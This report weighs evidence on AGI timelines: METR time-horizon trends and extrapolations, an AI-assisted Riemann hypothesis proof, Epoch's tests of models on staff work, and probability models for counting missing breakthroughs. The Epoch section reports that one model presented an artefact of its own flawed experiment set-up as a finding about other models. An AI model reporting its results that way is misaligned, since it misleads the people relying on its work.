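*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, increasing the number from 170 to 228. On the new set, the same model's horizon was an hour, with a plausible range from 32 minutes to an hour and 46 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also compares how fast horizons grew under the two sets.

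| Period of model releases | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress was faster in the later periods under both sets of tasks, which suggests a real acceleration. But the measured rate also depends on which tasks are used. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models were the same.

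Models soon became too capable for the revised tasks as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR's estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In November 2026 these tasks gave the 27-hour record and the doubling time of about 3.6 months mentioned earlier.

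Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's estimate. The two figures come from different tasks, so they need not match exactly.

An independent reanalysis supports the trend more than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although few people attempted most of the long ones. In the January set, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the other times. ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people,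 which would make those tasks look too short, but this possible bias remains untested.

### Extrapolating to a working month

A working year of 2,000 hours gives a working month of about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the 27-hour record. The horizon would have to double about 2.6 times (log₂ 6.2) to reach that length. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about nine months, until around August 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until around May 2028.

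The next table also accounts for possible error in the starting point. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 gives about 12 hours, and multiplying by the same factor gives about 62.

| Time per doubling | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 27 hours | Starting from 62 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 14 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 4.2 months | 16 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 27 months | 18 months | 10 months |

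Even in the slowest case, the horizon reaches one month in early 2029. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point shifts the date by only 1.2 doubling times. It matters much more whether the doubling continues, and whether a system with a month-long horizon could do month-long tasks in practice.

### What the horizon leaves out

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of somebody's job. METR times people who are new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who has worked on the same software for years would finish many of the tasks much faster, so a horizon measured against that person would be shorter.

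The tasks also come with clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study, and their results fell substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly documented or organised for a team to use.

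METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If every horizon keeps doubling, this helps the case that scaling and ordinary engineering could be enough, because areas with shorter horizons would still reach the required length, only later. An area whose horizon is a thousandth of software's is about ten doublings behind, which is three years if each doubling takes 3.6 months and almost six if each takes seven.

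The November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did find that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score, so these results show that they lag on such work but don't yet show a limit to what they can do.

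Figures from inside AI companies suggest how large the lag may be. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to a 50% horizon of three hours, a ninth of METR's record. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success, with extrapolated METR horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

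Naam's larger ratios depend on estimating METR horizons from another index of capability, so they are less direct than a comparison with METR's own measurements. But even a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend as METR's tasks, it would trail them by around 18 months. His more serious argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, if the gap keeps widening, METR's trend will become less and less informative about actual jobs.

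Calling any of this growth "exponential" also assumes a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, observes that AI has no such scale, as temperature has in degrees Celsius. Going from one hour to two and from 27 hours to 54 are both doublings of time, but nobody knows whether they are equal steps in ability. The same problem affects claims that AI has hit a wall because a benchmark score has stopped rising.

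### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive result of 2026 came from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a known estimate. Mathematicians had tried to prove his hypothesis for 167 years.

AI's progress on the Riemann hypothesis took only a few months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the proven minimum proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the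 region already known to contain them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the hypothesis that he found with Claude.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several proof-checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

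The proof was far easier to check than to understand. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no readable paper exists because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

How Alpöge and Claude divided the work matters to the dispute about scaling. They worked together for months. By Alpöge's account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can contribute new mathematical ideas and carry through an enormous argument, but weaker evidence that it can choose a direction, because an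 expert did that.

Other results depended less on human guidance. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. One of its internal models had already proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

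These proofs make it very hard to argue that AI only recombines what it has read. However, mathematical proofs are the clearest case of work that a computer can check, so the results don't show how well the methods would do where no checker exists.

### Failing at everyday work

Epoch AI has tested models under the less favourable conditions by giving them tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders judge the work against the same requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

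In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, and somebody has to find the mistakes before fixing them. The missing 35% may also contain the harder requirements. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

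One mistake by GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difficulty. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first. The error did not come from a lack of knowledge, since Astra could surely have described the problem if asked.

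The next round, in November, tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, and an agent that cannot recognise better work will find it hard to improve its own.

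The average scores were less discouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 82%, 17 points above its predecessor's score a month earlier. If the two rounds are comparable, one company's models improved quickly at work that sceptics consider difficult. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre to the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor. Epoch had earlier dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

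Progress has been even faster on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These projects are much messier than METR's software tasks, so the rise is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that can be scored automatically.

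Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its launch and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He found its remaining weaknesses hard to describe, because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. That makes it difficult for engineers to correct them and for sceptics to say which idea would fix them.

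### Compute or ideas?

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If he is right, recent gains are weaker evidence that larger training runs will bring more. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that surpassed all earlier models. Outsiders' estimates of the compute used were usually too high. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

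This counts against the simplest scaling argument, that companies can reach AGI by building larger versions of the same systems. It does not settle whether new ideas are necessary, because "algorithmic progress" covers everything from the transformer to better selection of training data.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these contributions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team retrained small models with individual innovations removed and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated that others added less than a further tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing older word-by-word networks with the transformer.

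The transformer's contribution had looked smaller in small models because its advantage grows with compute. Suppose that the loss of an older network falls as 1/C^0.04 and that of a newer one as 1/C^0.05. To match a newer network trained with compute C, the older one needs C^1.25, which is C^0.25 times as much. Each 10,000-fold increase in compute then makes the newer design's advantage ten times larger. (The exponents here are invented to keep the sum simple.)

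A sceptic can take this as proof that one deep idea contributed more than a decade of small improvements did, so the next stage will probably need another such idea. Someone who favours scaling can answer that the idea is already in use and becomes more valuable as spending on compute grows. The study fits both readings, and it ends before the reasoning models of 2024. But it undermines the view that progress came from many small improvements adding up, at least for the period it covers.

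The causes of the latest acceleration are less clear. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that reinforcement learning made some of the progress easier. It also raises the possibility that many algorithmic advances work only at larger scales, much as the transformer's advantage grows with scale. If so, researchers would find fewer of them once training runs stopped growing, and compute and ideas could not substitute for each other.

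How long progress can continue depends on which explanation is right. More research labour can keep producing improvements as long as there are any left to find, whereas the gains from one new training method may fade once companies have applied it everywhere it works.

### Why "no breakthrough needed" is hard to test

The trends cited as evidence for scaling already include the effects of new ideas. METR's data begin in 2019, and since then developers have learned to train models on human feedback, have them reason at length before answering, and let them use tools. METR's trend therefore reflects both growing compute and these new methods. Extending it to tasks that take a person a working month assumes that developers will keep finding ideas of similar importance, so even if the trend holds, it would not show that scaling alone was enough.

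The meaning of "current methods" also changes each year. In 2022 the phrase referred to models that answered immediately, and it now includes reasoning models and agents. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2031 after a company works out how to let a model safely update its own weights. Dario Amodei could call that a modest extension of ideas from 2025, and Demis Hassabis could count it as one of the breakthroughs he was waiting for, so neither would have to admit a mistake.

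A proper experiment would freeze the methods as of a certain date and increase only the compute. No company has a reason to pay for this at full scale, because it would be spending billions of dollars on a model it knew was outdated. Researchers can run the experiment on small models, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but the most important ideas may be ones that help only large models.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developments". A company would hardly hide well-known methods applied on a larger scale. The confidential information might be a collection of engineering details, or it might include a discovery that other researchers would call a breakthrough. With this information withheld, the proof of the Riemann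 hypothesis shows what Claude can do but not how new the methods used to develop it were.

### Results that would change minds

Sceptics should become much less confident if AI improves at judgement without any identifiable new method. Signs of this would include METR's staff starting to find AI-designed evaluations useful, or models meeting Epoch's employee standard on most of its tasks, including newly added ones that no developer could have trained for. The evidence would be stronger if a company published its methods and showed that the improvement came from making the model larger while keeping its design and training the same. If longer context windows and better notes raised the score for long-term memory well above zero, sceptics would also lose their clearest example of an ability that scaling has not improved.

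People who expect scaling to be enough would have reason to reconsider if results on checkable and uncheckable work continue to diverge. For example, an AI might reach a month-long (167-hour) horizon on METR's tasks in 2027 while OpenAI's agents still failed at half of their three-hour research tasks. A slowdown on the checkable tasks would be even harder to reconcile with their view. If compute kept growing and no model had passed the 167-hour mark by the middle of 2028, progress would have fallen behind even the old seven-month pace, despite more money, more researchers and extensive help from AI.

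Success by a rival approach would also be evidence that scaling is not enough. If a system from Yann LeCun's company used modest compute to master physical tasks that much larger language models could not learn, it would be hard to argue that those models had lacked only size.

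## How does a number of missing breakthroughs become a date?

A researcher who thinks AGI needs two more breakthroughs can't put a date on it without estimating how often breakthroughs arrive. If one arrives every four years on average, AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2033. A researcher who thinks only one breakthrough is missing, but expects them to arrive at a rate averaging one every ten years, would reach the same date.

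### From a rate to a probability

The simplest model assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random, averaging r a year, and that each wait is independent of the one before. The chance that none arrives in t years is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. If one breakthrough arrives every four years on average, r is 0.25, and the average over ten years is 2.5. The chance of none in that time is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, so the chance of at least one is about 92%.

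If AGI needs several breakthroughs, one after another, the calculation has to exclude every outcome with too few. The chance of exactly i breakthroughs in t years is e^(−rt)(rt)^i / i!, where i! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to i (and 0! is 1). The chance that at least k arrive is therefore

P = 1 − Σ e^(−rt)(rt)^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to i = k − 1

If two breakthroughs are missing, the faster rate gives an 8% chance that none has arrived and a 21% chance that exactly one has. That leaves a 71% chance that both have arrived. The table gives the results for two rates, counting from December 2026.

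| Breakthroughs missing | Within ten years, at one every four years | Even odds by | Within ten years, at one every ten years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2029 | 63% | 2033 |
| 2 | 71% | 2033 | 26% | 2043 |
| 5 | 11% | 2045 | 0.4% | 2073 |

These dates assume that AGI arrives as soon as the last breakthrough is made. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. With a similar delay after the last breakthrough, the chance of AGI within ten years at the faster rate would fall to 71% if one breakthrough is missing, 36% if two are and 1% if five are. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time, because most of those five years went into scaling up and companies already have the computers. That seems right for a breakthrough that runs on existing chips, but less so for one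 that needs a new kind of data, such as years of experience from robots.

### When the count is uncertain

Most researchers are unsure how many ideas are missing, so a forecast should average over the possibilities. Someone might put a 20% chance on none, 30% on one, 30% on two and 20% on five. At the faster rate, the chance of having all the necessary ideas within ten years is

0.2 × 100% + 0.3 × 92% + 0.3 × 71% + 0.2 × 11% = 71%

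At the slower rate, the same weights give 47%. The average count is 1.9, but assuming exactly two missing breakthroughs would give only 26% at that rate. The possibilities that AGI needs no breakthrough or just one contribute 39 of the 47 percentage points. A forecaster who uses only her best guess of the count can therefore badly underestimate the chance of an early date.

The sum is generous in treating AGI as certain within ten years if no breakthrough is needed. If ordinary engineering had only a 70% chance of producing AGI by then, both totals would fall by six points.

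### Working on several problems at once

Continual learning, world models and long-range planning may be separate problems that different teams can work on at the same time. If there are five such problems and each takes four years on average, each has a 92% chance of being solved within ten years. The chance of solving all five in that time is (1 − e^(−2.5))⁵, or 65%, compared with 11% if they must be solved one after another. Five problems worked on in parallel are then about as likely to be solved within ten years as a single problem at the slower rate.

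Much of this gain comes from doing more research. Five teams that each need four years on average start out making breakthroughs five times as fast as one such team. If the whole field averages one breakthrough every four years, and researchers move to the remaining problems whenever they solve one, the chance of solving all five goes back to 11%. If the researchers instead split evenly across the five problems and never move, the chance falls below 1%. The forecast therefore depends on whether the gaps on a list each have their own researchers and computers or have to share them.

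The 65% also assumes that the problems are independent. Suppose instead that they share an underlying difficulty, with an even chance that all five are easy or all five are hard. Each problem takes two and a half years on average if they are easy and ten if they are hard. The average rate is the same as before, but the chance of solving all five within ten years drops to 51%.

### How often have breakthroughs arrived?

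Alexander's list of landmark ideas has six entries: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. Six ideas since 1950 is about one every 13 years, while the three after 2010 arrived at a rate of about one every five years. The same list can therefore support a rate close to either one in the table. The recent pace may be faster because the field has grown, or it may only look faster because recent advances seem more important now than they will in 50 years.

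Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so an equally revolutionary idea has a 50% chance of arriving within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as big as deep learning, he gets a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. The formula gives a 53% chance of an idea as big as the transformer within ten years, and a 38% chance of one as big as deep learning. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new approach should still take an early date seriously.

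Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, count abilities instead of ideas. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that AI had gained a big new ability about every three years over the previous decade. It had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason, code and do some mathematics. It might still lack abilities such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding sights and sounds as fully as people do. At three years each, those three would take until about 2034.

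Their own dates were later. Erdil expected AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years earlier. One reason is that AI gained its abilities so far while compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about ten years, or about three orders of magnitude for each new ability. They estimated that compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that is enough for about one more ability.

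Better algorithms get more out of the available compute, but they also contributed to the earlier abilities. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a decade of algorithmic progress adds nearly eight orders of magnitude. The three past abilities would then have taken about 17 orders of magnitude from compute and algorithms combined, and three more would need another 17. Extra compute could supply at most four of these, leaving about 13 for algorithms. At the same rate of progress, that would take some 17 years, until the early 2040s.

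The weak point is the assumption that each new ability will be as hard to achieve as the last. Erdil has reasons to think the next ones are harder. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he argues that evolution suggests some abilities people find easy, such as common sense and handling routine physical tasks, are deeply complex. But AI's ability to stay coherent over long software tasks has since improved quickly, with METR's record rising from one hour to 27. Besiroglu said he would change his view substantially if an AI could finish an arbitrary new computer game for which it had little training data, which is a much broader test than METR's software tasks.

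### The Median Group's list of insights

The Median Group used a long history of insights instead of a short list of breakthroughs. It defined insights as advances in understanding that let machines do more with the same resources. The group is a non-profit formed around 2018 to study global catastrophic risks, according to the Timelines Wiki. *More Insight Timelines* notes that the group's list goes back to China's Han dynasty, which suggests how much the count depends on what qualifies as an insight.

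For its forecast, the group counted insights at least as significant as the long short-term memory network, a 1997 design widely used for language before the transformer. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the group fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945, which assumes a constant pace. Users then guess what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If researchers found 80% of them in the first 75 years, the rest would take another 19 years. If they found half, the rest would take 75 years, and if they found a tenth, 675 years.

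Such guesses can be far too low. Since 2012, the economist Robin Hanson has run a small informal survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts reports that they generally estimated their subfields had come less than 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years. At that pace, going all the way would take more than two centuries. Language processing has since advanced much faster.

Users who don't want to guess a single share can use a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that AGI needs vastly more insights than anyone has found. In a simple version, if researchers have found n insights, the chance that m more will be enough is

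P = 1 − (n / (n + m))ᵃ

The smaller a is, the more likely AGI is to need a huge number of further insights. If insights arrive at a constant pace from 1945 onward, n/(n + m) equals 75/(75 + t) for a date t years after 2020. Setting a to 1/4 then gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2050 and 17% by 2100, and the chance reaches 50% only after the year 3100. Epoch AI reports similar results for the group's own model, with 8% by 2050, 15% by 2100 and a median beyond the year 3000.

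The median is so late because, with a at 1/4, there is an even chance that AGI needs more than 16 times as many insights as researchers had found by 2020. We cannot determine from the record of past discoveries whether that is true. If a were 1, the same record would give even odds of AGI by 2095. The model's output therefore depends more on the choice of distribution than on the history of AI.

Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, and gave this one only 3%. Its constant pace may be too fast, because the easiest insights may already be gone, or too slow, because a larger field may find the rest more quickly. The group later revised its model but still assumed that AGI depends on accumulating insights, so the model is of little use to someone who thinks that scaling is enough.

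### Starting from ignorance

Davidson (2021) forecasts AGI without guessing how much of the work is done. His report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort researchers have put in and that they have not built AGI. He then asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built in the coming years.

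He treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The traditional tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 70 years without AGI, it gives a chance of 1 in 72 for the next year. But it would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore lets the user choose the starting chance:

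E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

E(p) is the estimated chance of success next year, 1/N is the chance in the first year, and n is the number of failed years so far. Failures lower the estimate less when v, which he calls "virtual successes", is larger. He mostly sets v to 1.

If the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the first year and 70 years have passed without success, the chance for next year is 1 in 370. The chance of ten more failures in a row is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. Most of the terms cancel, leaving 369/379, so the chance that AGI arrives within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

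| Chance in the first year of research | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who cites those failures as the reason AGI is very unlikely soon is therefore relying mostly on an unstated belief that it was extremely hard to begin with.

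Davidson arrived at 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other goals. He listed 11 ambitious projects that scientific fields had completed, in a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he more cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300. A comparison with notable mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170, but he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI. He considered all these comparisons weak and thought that anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

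His published figures are higher than 2.6%, partly because they cover the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. That alone gives 4%. He also tried measuring research effort instead of years, counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as one trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, and the number of researchers across all American research by about 4%, so he counted each year of AI research as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 then become 159 trials and the next 16 years become 40, so the chance by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The same method gives about 5% for the ten years from 2026.

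Counting increases in compute gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. He expected chips to become a hundred times cheaper by then, and spending on the largest training run to reach between $100 million and $100 billion. He gave half the weight to versions of this method that start counting only when computers approach the power of the brain, which leaves few past failures to lower the estimate. Combining all three methods, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave an overall chance of 8% by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

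The person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson thought the model's near-term figures were too high, because AI systems at the time fell far short of AGI. That objection is much weaker now, and anyone who starts from 2.6% in 2026 has good reason to revise it upwards.

Davidson's model also helps in judging the two previous approaches. Lindy's law is Laplace's rule in another form and likewise overestimates the chance of quick success. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month, which should be expected to last much more than another month because most buildings do. The Median Group's exponent a plays roughly the same role as v, for which Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With a value of 1/4, a long record of failure would lower the probability of AGI more than he thinks reasonable.

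He also tested what happens if AGI requires several separate achievements. If the chance of success in the first century of research is held constant, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing several makes success in the earliest years less likely, which leaves more of the probability for later. This version treats the number of achievements already made as unknown, so only one may be left. It therefore doesn't account for what somebody knows if they are confident that five remain. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) likewise advises against the model for anyone who knows what fraction of the progress is complete.

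### Objections to counting

People often recognise breakthroughs only in hindsight. In 2024 many observers thought that progress was slowing, just as reinforcement learning was starting to produce reasoning models, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. People can also underestimate afterwards how hard a breakthrough was. When Patel suggested that reasoning had taken only about 1% more compute, Besiroglu replied that reasoning would have looked insurmountable in 2015. Researchers first needed models trained on trillions of words, and ways to run them fast enough to train them on long problems.

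A partial remedy is to fix the standard in advance and apply it to both past and future, as the Median Group did with its 1997 benchmark. The rate and the list of what is missing must also use the same unit. Rates usually count ideas, such as the transformer, whereas the lists usually count abilities, such as planning. If three new ideas could supply five missing abilities, the chance of gaining all five within ten years at the faster rate would be 46%, compared with 11% if each ability needed its own idea.

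A list can also miss gaps that appear only when somebody uses the system. Erdil's example was a Claude model playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. It could probably have explained how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours. He thinks people make the same mistake about jobs. Travel agents book flights, but that is a small part of their work, and the other parts may need abilities that nobody has listed.

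A forecaster can allow for an incomplete list by adding possible hidden gaps. If she knows of two missing breakthroughs and thinks there is an even chance of two more that nobody has noticed, her probability of AGI within ten years at the faster rate falls from 71% to 48%. Lists can also be too long. Scaling closed much of the language gap on Stuart Russell's list, so she should also allow for listed gaps that close without a new idea.

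Many small ideas might together produce as much progress as one large one. *The case for AGI by 2030* divides recent progress into four drivers, including larger base models, training them to reason and giving them longer to think, and notes that many supposed limits of deep learning were overcome within a couple of years. *Foom and Doom 1* takes the possibility of a sudden leap seriously but concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Still, AI Impacts found ten events in the history of technology that each brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the earlier rate, on some measure.

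The date would be much more predictable if many small improvements could replace one breakthrough. A single breakthrough with an average wait of four years has a 95% chance of taking between about five weeks and 15 years. If 20 small improvements arriving at five a year could replace it, the average wait would still be four years, but the 95% range would shrink to between about two and a half and six years. There is some reason to doubt that small improvements can replace a breakthrough, since Gundlach and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that the transformer contributed more than the small improvements they tested.

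The rate of breakthroughs may also change. Alexander argues that companies have little reason to bet on a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stalled, they would try the many proposals they already have, and a replacement might come within months. Past gaps between breakthroughs would then be a poor guide to the timing of the next, provided that one of those proposals works.

AI could raise the rate further by helping with research. Doubling it from one breakthrough every four years to one every two would raise the ten-year chance of five breakthroughs from 11% to 56%. But the number of researchers grew enormously while the pace of breakthroughs seems to have stayed constant, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. If so, AI would have to add more research effort than the field's usual growth to increase the pace.

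Davidson's method of counting researcher-years gives a rough estimate of how much AI could raise the chance of AGI by speeding up research. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then kept growing at 11% a year, the next decade would contain about 28 years' worth of trials at the old pace. The chance of AGI within those ten years would rise from 5% to 13%.

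## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Some famous early predictions of human-level AI were decades too optimistic, but in recent years AI systems have succeeded on several hard tests far sooner than researchers and superforecasters expected. Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, so the record consists of forecasts of smaller milestones and predictions whose dates have already passed.

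### Early optimists and early polls

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work a man can do". This is close to the definition of HLMI used in later surveys, and no machine came near to meeting it by 1985. Many of his colleagues were more cautious, although people often cite Simon as proof that AI experts are always too optimistic. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and most said 50 years or more. Bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones, so a collection of public statements probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

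*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of a collection of AI forecasts, analysed 95 predictions. It found that experts contradicted each other considerably and that their dates looked just like those of non-experts and of earlier predictions that had failed. Experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison with non-experts was mistaken, and Armstrong and Sotala both agree. Their spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column on how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped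 the predictions by the forecasters' backgrounds.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. The table doesn't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the dates differ by about a century, so many must be wrong, but their overall distribution could still be informative. It also notes that older and newer predictions look fairly similar, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events.

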